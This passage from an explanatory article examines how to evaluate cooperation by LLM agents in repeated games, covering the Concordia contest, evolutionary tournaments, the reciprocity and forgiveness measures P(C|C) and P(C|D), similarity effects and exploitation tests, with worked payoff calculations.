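The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia contest applied the same approach to language models. Concordia is a text simulation in which agents write what they want to do and another model, the "Game Master", decides what happens. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted an agent. All agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it, such as memory, prompts and planning steps.

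There were five settings:

- **Reality show:** contestants talk and then play rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt.
- **Pub coordination:** friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **Labour action:** workers decide whether to strike, which raises everyone's wages only if enough of them join.
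- **State formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and then have to keep to it.

The teams practised on public scenarios. The organisers then evaluated the agents on 14 held-out ones, using both resident and visitor tests. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest possible scores in a scenario. Only five clearly beat a baseline called the "rational agent". Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points where a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

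Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so some of the low scores probably come from overfitting. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. The 0.426 is therefore a result for one small model in late 2024 and a poor guide to what current models can do.

This contest could have distinguished a naive cooperator from a reciprocator only in some of the held-out scenarios, where the organisers added uncooperative partners. The protocol defines the score as the proportion of agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. The organisers chose settings in which an agent does well only by finding mutual gains, and gave it mostly cooperative partners. With those partners, a naive cooperator and a reciprocator behave alike and should score alike.

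Retaliation raises a count of cooperative play only when it gets the partner to cooperate. Against a partner that always defects, refusing to cooperate protects the agent but adds nothing to the count. In practice the contest derived its scores from each agent's own returns, so an exploited agent would have scored lower, but averaging over many friendly scenarios makes that loss small. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with one defector among ten partners, always cooperate averages 27 points per partner and tit-for-tat averages 27.9, provided the other nine never defect first.

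The poor results on discouraging antisocial behaviour come closest to suggesting naivety, but an agent that spotted the offender and wanted to stop it could also fail because it was bad at persuasion.

The contest ended with cross-play between the five leading agents and the baseline, and the order changed considerably. The organisers ranked agents by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. The agent that had led the evaluation with 1588 came last with 1433, below the baseline. It chose among several "expert" personalities to counter whichever opponents it met. The winner, fourth in the evaluation, looked for common ground with the others while considering its own expected profit. Three voting-based methods applied to the same cross-play all kept the same winner but put the former leader fourth instead of last. With so few agents this is only an illustration,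 but the ranking against the organisers' partners poorly predicted how the finalists would do against each other.

### An average is a choice of weights

Any single score adds up results against different partners. If the tested agent i earns u(i, j) against partner j, its score is

Vᵢ = Σ wⱼ u(i, j),

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Giving every partner the same weight looks neutral, but then the weights depend on how the tester drew up the list. If the pool contains two cooperative bots that behave almost identically, that behaviour counts double. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) makes the same point about tournaments, where the number of times two strategies meet can change the overall result a great deal.

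*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) covers 195 strategies in 45,686 computer tournaments with varying entrants. Different strategies did best in different types of tournament, and the best predictors of success compared a strategy with the field around it. In standard tournaments, the best cooperation rate was about the same as the median entrant's. It was about a tenth of the median when matches could end at random, and about 60% of the median when there were random errors. So no single cooperation rate is right in every field, even for an agent that cares only about its own points.

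If the tester knows where the agent will work, the weights should match the partners it will meet there. An agent that will buy from the same ten suppliers for years should be tested mostly against repeat partners with something to lose. If the use is unknown, it's better to publish the result against each partner so that readers can apply their own weights.

Scoring an agent by its worst result avoids weights, but it perversely rewards agents that never cooperate. In the ten-round matches, always cooperate gets 0 from its worst partner, tit-for-tat gets 9 and always defect gets 10. An agent can avoid losing anything to a defector only by never trying to cooperate with anybody. A worst-case score therefore needs a second requirement, such as a minimum score with willing partners.

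Another option is to vary the mix of partners and report the result for each mix. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for group games, some with a "collective" attitude and some with a "selfish" one. For each model, they then combined its collective and selfish strategies in every proportion, in groups of 4 to 256 players, and measured the group's total payoff. In a public goods game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups did well even when every member was selfish. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the total fell sharply once the collective share dropped to around 40%. An average over all the mixes would not show where that drop occurs, which somebody running such a group needs to know.

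### Letting the mix evolve

The weights can also change as a result of the scores themselves. If users copy whatever agent earned the most for their neighbours, better-scoring agents become more common, and everyone's future partners change. Replicator dynamics is the standard model of this process. Let xᵢ be the share of strategy i in the population. Its average payoff is fᵢ = Σ xⱼ u(i, j), and the average for the whole population is f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ. The share in the next generation is

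xᵢ′ = xᵢ · fᵢ / f̄.

A strategy that earns 10% more than average thus grows by 10%. The table shows how the three familiar strategies fare when they start with equal shares and play ten-round matches.

| Generation | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Average points, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0, 23.0, 24.7 |
| 1 | 29.6% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 19.1, 22.3, 23.2 |
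| 2 | 26.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 18.3, 21.8, 21.8 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 17.6, 21.3, 19.5 |
| 6 | 16.0% | 45.3% | 38.7% | 18.4, 21.9, 18.2 |
| 10 | 13.5% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 23.8, 25.7, 18.0 |
| 20 | 13.8% | 85.8% | 0.4% | 29.9, 29.9, 19.0 |

The defectors gain at first, at the expense of the naive cooperators. By generation 2 there are fewer naive cooperators to exploit, and tit-for-tat earns slightly more than defection, 21.81 to 21.80. The defectors still earn more than the population average for a little longer, so their share peaks at 41% in generation 4 and then collapses.

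The naive cooperators survive, though, and settle at about 14% of the population. Once the defectors have gone, they earn 30 points a match, the same as tit-for-tat. A tester who looked only at payoffs in the final generation would rate the two equal, because tit-for-tat has eliminated the defectors that would have shown the difference. The naive share can then drift, and if it rises above 4/9, a newly arrived defector will out-earn everyone and defectors will spread again.

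The outcome also depends on the starting mix. Suppose that 80% of the population starts as always-cooperators, 10% as defectors and 10% as tit-for-tat players. The defectors gain so much by exploiting the always-cooperators that they make up 94% of the population by generation 10. Tit-for-tat is down to 5.5%, just below the 1/17 (5.9%) it needs to outscore defectors once the always-cooperators are gone. It keeps shrinking, and the defectors take over. So a tester who uses replicator dynamics still has to choose weights, but only for the first generation.

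### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of this kind that included language models. Each began with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten scripted strategies and two models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Every agent played the prisoner's dilemma against every other agent, with the usual payoffs. The models were given the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that it would end after each round, and they produced a written reason for every move. After each of the first four phases, strategies gained or lost copies according to their average points per move. The researchers squared the ratio of each strategy's score to the average score to speed up selection.

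The tournaments differed mainly in the chance that a match would end after each round. At 10%, a match can last a long time, while at 75% it lasts 1.3 rounds on average. In one of the 10% tournaments, the researchers also kept reintroducing an agent that moves at random into the population. The table gives the results for the stronger pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Chance of ending after each round | OpenAI cooperation rate | Gemini cooperation rate | OpenAI copies at the end | Gemini copies at the end |
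|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 10%, random agent put back | 87.3% | 84.4% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0 | 16 |

OpenAI's model had the higher cooperation rate every time. It made a small gain in the plain 10% tournament but was extinct by the third phase of the 75% tournament, where Gemini switched to defecting almost without exception and took over two-thirds of the population. A ranking by cooperation rate would have put OpenAI's model first in the 75% tournament, even though it was eliminated.

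Payne and Alloui-Cros describe OpenAI's model as a "sucker" in that tournament, but it wasn't an unconditional cooperator. It never defected first, and after a partner had exploited it, it cooperated again only about one time in six. Matches were so short that it rarely got a second move, so its 95.7% cooperation rate mostly reflects its opening moves. Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat also open with cooperation, and they disappeared in the same phase. Each round had a 75% chance of being the last, which is too high for even grim trigger to sustain cooperation. The model's fault was failing to adjust to a game in which retaliation comes too late to matter, rather than failing to retaliate.

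The copying rule also exaggerated the result. Payne and Alloui-Cros report nearly equal average scores in the 75% tournament, 2.171 points per move for OpenAI's model and 2.207 for Gemini. Under their formula, a strategy with two copies rounds down to zero only if it earns less than half the average. But whenever rounding left too many agents, the researchers removed the surplus from the lowest scorers, which probably eliminated OpenAI's model.

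At 25% the rounding had the opposite effect. No strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases, not even the one that moves at random. A strategy with two copies has to score about 12% above the average to gain a third, or 13% below it to lose one, so moderate differences in score would not have changed the number of copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead see a "sweet spot" for stability here. They ran each tournament only once, so the gaps of a single copy in the table could easily be luck.

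The last tournament started with four copies each of three models, a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and the random agent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 95.8% of its moves and OpenAI's model in 95.7%, so their cooperation rates could not have predicted which would do better. Claude 3 Haiku grew to five copies, while OpenAI's model shrank to three.

### Strategies written in advance

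Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in words instead of choosing each move. ChatGPT-4o then turned these strategies into programs. This lets a user inspect a strategy before it plays, and it avoids the mistakes that models make when they read a long list of moves. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The researchers repeated this with three styles of prompt, of which one described the game directly, another also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation.

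Twelve players then competed in matches of 1,000 rounds. After each set of matches, a copy of one player, selected with probability proportional to its points, replaced another player chosen at random. This Moran process ran until all twelve players had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's probability of winning would equal its starting share, which serves as a baseline.

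In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across all combinations of model and prompt. In the rows with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Starting players (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Baseline | Willis and colleagues, 6 combinations | Zúñiga Bolívar, 12 combinations |
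|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4, 4, 4, with errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8, 2, 2, with errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

When the attitudes started with equal shares and there were no errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 newer combinations and the neutral attitude in the other two. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the cooperative bias of the older models has persisted. The count of ten is less reliable than it looks, because some margins over neutral were tiny, such as 39% to 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after self-criticism. Cooperative and neutral strategies also often behave almost identically, so it hardly matters which of them wins. A more reliable finding is that aggression took over less often than its baseline in all 12 combinations.

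These matches were about 750 times as long as those in which OpenAI's cooperative model went extinct, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The strategies labelled "cooperative" that spread through these populations were also reciprocal rather than naive. Willis and colleagues observed that most cooperative and neutral strategies open with cooperation and then play something like tit-for-tat. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in practically every round with each other but in only 37% of rounds with aggressive ones.

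The starting mix and the errors mattered about as much as the choice of model. Errors helped aggression in every newer combination that started from equal shares, perhaps because a deliberate defection is harder to recognise when accidents are common. With both an aggressive majority and errors, aggression beat its 67% baseline in three of the twelve combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most aggressive outcomes under those conditions and GPT-5.4 Mini's direct prompt produced the fewest, which fits the contrast that Payne and Alloui-Cros found between the two companies' models. But the two Gemini models also differed considerably from each other. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so some of the differences may come from programming.

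### Larger groups

Both of these experiments used two-player games, where an agent can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. But in the group games of Willis, Zhao and colleagues, players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so withholding cooperation to punish a free rider also hurts the rest of the group.

To see which attitudes would spread, the researchers simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude and tend to copy users with higher payoffs. The games were a public goods game, a "collective risk" game in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a shared resource that runs out if too many players take too much. The table shows the populations after 2,000 generations, with total payoff scaled from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

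| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and most of the possible gains disappeared. The payoffs of the public goods game partly explain this. A contribution costs the player 1 and returns 2/n to them in a group of n, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Another reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective players by chance, and other users then see how well those players did and copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64.

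The simulation leaves out communication, reputation and any reason to choose an agent except its payoff, so it doesn't forecast what real users will do. It does show that a good record in pairs may not carry over to large anonymous groups. A tester whose agent will share a resource with hundreds of others should include groups of about that size in the test.

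## Measuring reciprocity and forgiveness

Whatever partners a tester chooses, the simplest way to tell a reciprocator from a naive cooperator is to compare how often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated in the previous round with how often it cooperates after its partner defected.

### Two rates instead of one

- **P(C|C)** is how often the agent cooperates in the round after its partner cooperated.
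- **P(C|D)** is how often it cooperates in the round after its partner defected. This is the usual measure of forgiveness.

The difference between them, P(C|C) − P(C|D), measures reciprocity. The table shows where some familiar strategies fall.

| Strategy | P(C\|C) | P(C\|D) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
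| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one-third | 100% | 33% | 67 points |

A tester needs both rates to distinguish a naive cooperator from an agent that always defects. Neither reacts to its partner, so the difference between the rates is zero for both.

The overall cooperation rate after the first round is a mixture of the two. If partners cooperated in a share q of the preceding rounds, then

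p = q · P(C|C) + (1 − q) · P(C|D).

For tit-for-tat this comes to p = q, so its cooperation rate describes its partners and nothing else.

Measures that look back only one round can miss how an agent responds to earlier moves. Suppose a partner defects once, in round 3 of 10, and cooperates otherwise. Tit-for-tat has a P(C|C) of 100% and a P(C|D) of 0%. Grim trigger also has a P(C|D) of 0%, but it keeps defecting after the partner returns to cooperation, so its P(C|C) drops to 25%. Its refusal to forgive therefore lowers P(C|C) and doesn't change the forgiveness rate, P(C|D). *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes another difficult case, 2-step copy, which repeats the partner's move from two rounds ago. Against a partner that tosses a coin, this strategy scores 50% on both measures, the same as an agent that ignores its partner and cooperates half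 the time.

### How much forgiveness is enough?

Generous tit-for-tat recovers from accidents but makes defection more rewarding, so the tester has to ask how generous an agent should be. Suppose two players each forgive a defection with probability g, and one defects by accident. They take turns forgiving or retaliating, so they retaliate (1 − g)/g times on average before one of them forgives.

The table gives the consequences with the usual payoffs. The last two columns assume a long game without errors.

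| Forgiveness (g) | Average retaliations after one accident | Cooperation between two copies, 1% errors | Points per round for an always-defector | Points per round for a partner that defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no end | 50% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 92% | 1.4 | 2.65 |
| 33% | 2 | 97% | 2.33 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 98% | 3 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 99% | 5 | 4 |

A small amount of forgiveness provides most of the benefit. Forgiving one defection in ten raises cooperation between copies of the same strategy from 50% to 92%, while giving an always-defector only 0.4 more points a round. Payne and Alloui-Cros used this 10% forgiveness rate in their tournaments.

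With these payoffs, a player can safely forgive at most one-third of defections. A partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting gets 5 points whenever it defects, because it has just cooperated, and an average of 3g whenever it cooperates, where g is the probability that the player forgives a defection. The partner's overall average of (5 + 3g)/2 exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation once g is above 1/3.

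The right amount of forgiveness also depends on whether the defection looks like an accident. An agent that forgives a first lapse but not a fourth could have the same P(C|D) as one that forgives at random. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) avoided part of this problem by testing models against opponents with different rates of defection, which is still a good design even though the models are old. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

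Cooperating after a defection can also be a deliberate attempt to repair trust. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), models such as Llama 3.3 70B often treat cooperation after an early defection as a signal that may do this. A high P(C|D) could reflect either such signaling or a failure to notice the defection. To tell them apart, a tester would have to check whether the agent stops cooperating when the partner keeps defecting.

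### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured both rates in 25 models from seven developers. The full study covers 38 games and 51,906 trials. The reciprocity figures come from ten "cooperation games", including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. In most games the models played ten rounds, knew that number in advance and saw the whole history. The options were labelled with neutral letters.

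Overall cooperation rates in these games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of the partners' preceding moves that were cooperative.

| Model | Cooperation rate | P(C\|C) | P(C\|D) | Partners' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
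| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

None of the 25 models was a naive cooperator. The most forgiving, Ministral 14B, cooperated after 24.1% of defections, and Opus 4.6, which had the highest cooperation rate, played almost like tit-for-tat. All six Claude models here forgave less than 9% of defections, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros had found the older Claude 3 Haiku the most forgiving of the models they tested from three companies.

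Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. Affonso calls it "anti-reciprocal" and warns that a partner could learn to defect to make it cooperate.

The last column matters because the models didn't all face the same partners. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The nine frontier models played only the scripts, with one trial each. Affonso takes the gap of about 30 points between the Haiku models and the larger Claude models as a sign that more capable Claude models cooperate more.

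The two conditional rates allow a correction for how often each model's partners cooperated. From round 2 onwards, they imply a cooperation rate of 68% for Opus 4.6 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku's rate would have been 51%, closing a little under half of the gap. The correction is only approximate, since some of Haiku's partners defected because Haiku had. Even with partners as cooperative as Opus's, GPT-5 Nano would have cooperated less than 2% of the time.

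The finer distinctions are also fragile because each combination was run only once. Affonso labels Opus 4.6 a "strict reciprocator" and Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder", partly because the second group forgives less than 3% of defections. But Opus cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini after 5 of 181, so the labels depend on a difference of three decisions. GPT-4.1 is labelled a strict reciprocator even though its rate of 1.5% is below the limit. Exact tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection, so it would count as a grudge-holder under these thresholds, although it retaliates for only one round.

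Pooling the ten games also makes defections harder to interpret. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff is 7 points instead of 5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than they would get by always cooperating. A defection in that game may therefore be part of a sensible turn-taking arrangement.

The figures also apply only to the model versions tested. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. To know how a newer model behaves, a tester has to run the test again.

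### Does Claude cooperate for its own sake?

In the tenth and last round, where a self-interested player should defect, Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for the larger Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

Ordinary reciprocity could produce the same number. If a share q of partners had cooperated in round 9, the two conditional rates predict a final-round rate of

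92.8q + 4.5(1 − q),

which equals 56.9 when q is about 0.59. So an Opus that went on reciprocating exactly as before would reach 57% if 59% of its partners had cooperated the round before. Partners cooperated in 72% of the first nine rounds, so they would have to have become less cooperative by the end. Opus's own behaviour fits that. It cooperated in 69% to 79% of games in rounds 2 to 7, but in only 40 of 72 games in round 9. In round 10 the count was 41, so there is no sign that the last round changed anything.

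Exact tit-for-tat, which has no values, would also cooperate in most final rounds against partners like these. Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas used 13 scripts. If those with no stated opening move start by cooperating, nine will cooperate with tit-for-tat in round 9, three will defect, and one will move at random. Tit-for-tat copies these moves in the final round, so it would cooperate in 73% of final rounds.

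A model that valued cooperation for its own sake should keep cooperating with partners that have defected, and Opus rarely does. It could instead have the more limited motive of returning cooperation. Either way, it doesn't defect in the last round for a gain its partner can't punish. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54.1% in round 9 to zero in round 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. These sudden drops are better evidence about motives than the level of cooperation in the last round.

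Other experiments also make a terminal value less likely, although they used different Claude models. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds with a known end. Four of the five, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, cooperated in every round of every game. Only GPT-5 defected at the end, so final-round cooperation is not unique to Claude. In a separate test, adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 defect almost always.

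Affonso has published the raw moves, so anyone could check the explanation by splitting Opus's final-round decisions by the partner's move in round 9. If Opus still cooperated about 93% of the time after cooperation and 5% after defection, reciprocity accounts for the 57%. If it often cooperated with partners that had just defected, the case for a terminal value would be stronger. The split would leave perhaps 43 decisions in one group and 29 in the other, so a firm answer needs more games. It would also help to add a partner scripted to cooperate for nine rounds, and to tell only half of the agents how long the game will last.

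### Four responses to the last round

The two rates also don't account for the agent's own last move. Cooperating after being exploited is different from cooperating after both sides defected, but P(C|D) combines the two.

Pal and colleagues separated them by describing each possible outcome of the previous round to the models and asking for the next move, 50 times per outcome. This method also covers situations that an agent seldom reaches in play. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated, with two standard strategies for comparison.

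| Player | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

Claude Sonnet 4 never forgave a partner straight after being exploited, but always returned to cooperation after both had defected. A partner that always defects would therefore exploit it every other round, alternating between 5 points and 1. That averages 3 points, the same as cooperating. If the game might end after any round, defecting becomes slightly better because the 5 comes first. This explains why Pal and colleagues found that Claude's strategy is an equilibrium in an endless game but not in one with a 1% chance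 of stopping after each round.

The four responses can be condensed into separate measures of how far the agent follows its partner and how far it follows itself. Write p(CD) for the probability of cooperating after the agent cooperated and the partner defected, and the other three in the same way. Then

reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)],

persistence = ½ [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)].

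Reciprocity is the average effect of the partner's last move on the agent's next move, with the agent's own last move held fixed. Persistence is the average effect of the agent's own last move, with the partner's held fixed. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Han and colleagues use these measures in their payoff-scaling study and add a third, matching, which is the tendency to cooperate after both players made the same move. Win-stay-lose-shift has a matching score of 1 and scores 0 on the other two measures.

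For Llama, reciprocity is ½ (1.00 + 0.98 − 0.26 − 0.56) = 0.58 and persistence is ½ (1.00 + 0.26 − 0.98 − 0.56) = −0.14. By these figures, Llama clearly reciprocates and shows some forgiveness, and Pal and colleagues describe it as a version of generous tit-for-tat. Affonso, however, found the same model to be anti-reciprocal, and *The Memory Curse* lists it among the consistent cooperators.

Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement. Pal and colleagues showed the model one previous round of a standard prisoner's dilemma and asked for a single letter. Affonso showed the whole history, used randomised letters and pooled ten games. Affonso's notes suggest that the letter standing for cooperation could change between rounds, which might confuse a weaker model that reads the history literally. Even small changes to a prompt can have large effects, as when Llama switched from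 generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger after Pal and colleagues replaced "several rounds" with a stated chance of ending. A reciprocity score, like a cooperation rate, therefore describes a model's behaviour under a particular prompt.

### A false sign of anti-reciprocity

Some researchers compare only the two outcomes in which the players' moves differed, and treat p(CD) − p(DC) as a measure of reciprocity. The reasoning seems sound at first. The partner defected in the first case and cooperated in the second, so a positive difference suggests that the agent rewards defection. But the agent's own move also differs between the two cases. Subtracting the formula for reciprocity from the one for persistence gives

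p(CD) − p(DC) = persistence − reciprocity.

Suppose an agent cooperates with these probabilities:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperated** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Agent defected** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In both rows, the agent's cooperation is 0.2 higher after its partner cooperated, so its reciprocity is 0.2. It also tends to repeat its own moves, with a persistence of 0.6. The shortcut gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a researcher who read this as a response to the partner would call the agent anti-reciprocal.

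Han and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The table shows their estimates, with the shortcut calculated from them.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.404 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 | 0.844 |

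The shortcut would make all five models look anti-reciprocal, but only Qwen's reciprocity is actually negative. Each model's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. The margin is narrow for Claude and large for Gemini, Grok and Qwen.

Han and colleagues conclude that the agents condition more strongly on their own past moves than on their partner's. That describes the records fairly, but it need not mean that the models tend to repeat themselves. If an agent always cooperates in half of its games and always defects in the other half, its last move perfectly predicts its next one in the pooled records, so persistence is 1. Within each game, however, the agent follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on its last move.

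Something similar probably happened with Qwen. Han and colleagues told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and pooled the results in their estimates. Qwen cooperated 7.2% of the time under the first instruction and 79.8% under the second. This reversal may come from the story in the prompt, a criminal interrogation in which "cooperative" could mean cooperative with the police. If Qwen had cooperated at random at these two rates, with no memory of earlier rounds, the pooled records would still show a persistence of about 0.54, which is most of the 0.749 in the table. Pooling explains little of Claude's figure, because the instruction changed its behaviour far less.

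Pooling can also make an agent look reciprocal when it isn't. Suppose the agent that always cooperates in half of its games and always defects in the other half plays ten-round matches against tit-for-tat. Its partner cooperates throughout the first kind of match and defects after the opening round of the second. The pooled rates are P(C|C) = 90% and P(C|D) = 0%, close to the figures for Opus 4.6. The agent never reacts to anything, and the two rates differ because tit-for-tat copies its moves.

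Opus probably did react, since Affonso reports that the larger Claude models cooperated fully with a partner that always cooperates and much less with one that always defects, and neither partner adapts. But the surest protection is to include a partner whose moves the tester has drawn at random in advance. Those moves can't depend on what the agent does, so in enough games any gap between P(C|C) and P(C|D) must come from the agent's response. The tester should also compute the rates separately for each game and prompt before averaging them.

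### Who the partner is

An agent may also cooperate because of who it thinks its partner is, before the partner has done anything. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by giving nine models a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar they were to their partner. P(C|C) and P(C|D) are undefined in this test because there was no earlier round to respond to.

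When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. That includes Claude Haiku 4.5, which is hard to reconcile with that smaller model having cooperation as a terminal value. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated fully at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten samples, and never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

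Cooperating with a similar partner can be self-interested. Suppose two players are both cooperating for 3 points each, and one considers defecting. If its partner reasons the same way and will also defect with probability b, defecting earns 1 point with probability b and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4b on average. That is less than 3 whenever b is above 1/2. The argument is controversial because the player's choice is only evidence of what a similar partner will choose and doesn't cause it. Kundu and colleagues found that the models usually wrote about maximising their own payoff in their reasoning, and seldom about the welfare of both players. Arguments of this kind became more common as the score rose.

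The source of the score mattered much less and made little difference to whether the models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to rolls of a die. Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from dice or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified those scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

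An agent that knows it is playing a copy of itself may cooperate because of that label, and a tester may mistake this for reciprocity. A dishonest partner could also falsely claim to be similar. To separate the effects of label and behaviour, the tester can vary them independently, for example by telling the agent that a defecting script is its near copy and that a cooperating script is a stranger. A reciprocator should soon stop cooperating with the first and keep cooperating with the second.

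## Testing whether an agent can be exploited

An agent can react to defection and still lose a lot before it does. To find out how much, a tester pairs it with an exploiter, a partner that tries to profit from the agent's cooperation, and measures two things:

- **Exploitation loss** is how much less the agent earned than it could have secured alone, whatever its partner did.
- **Exploiter gain** is how much more the exploiter earned than it would have by cooperating with the same agent throughout.

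In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting, which adds up to at least 10 points over ten rounds. The table compares two agents that each play ten rounds against an opponent that always defects.

| Agent | Agent's points | Exploitation loss | Exploiter's points | Its points if it had cooperated | Exploiter gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
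| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 1 | 14 | 30 | −16 |

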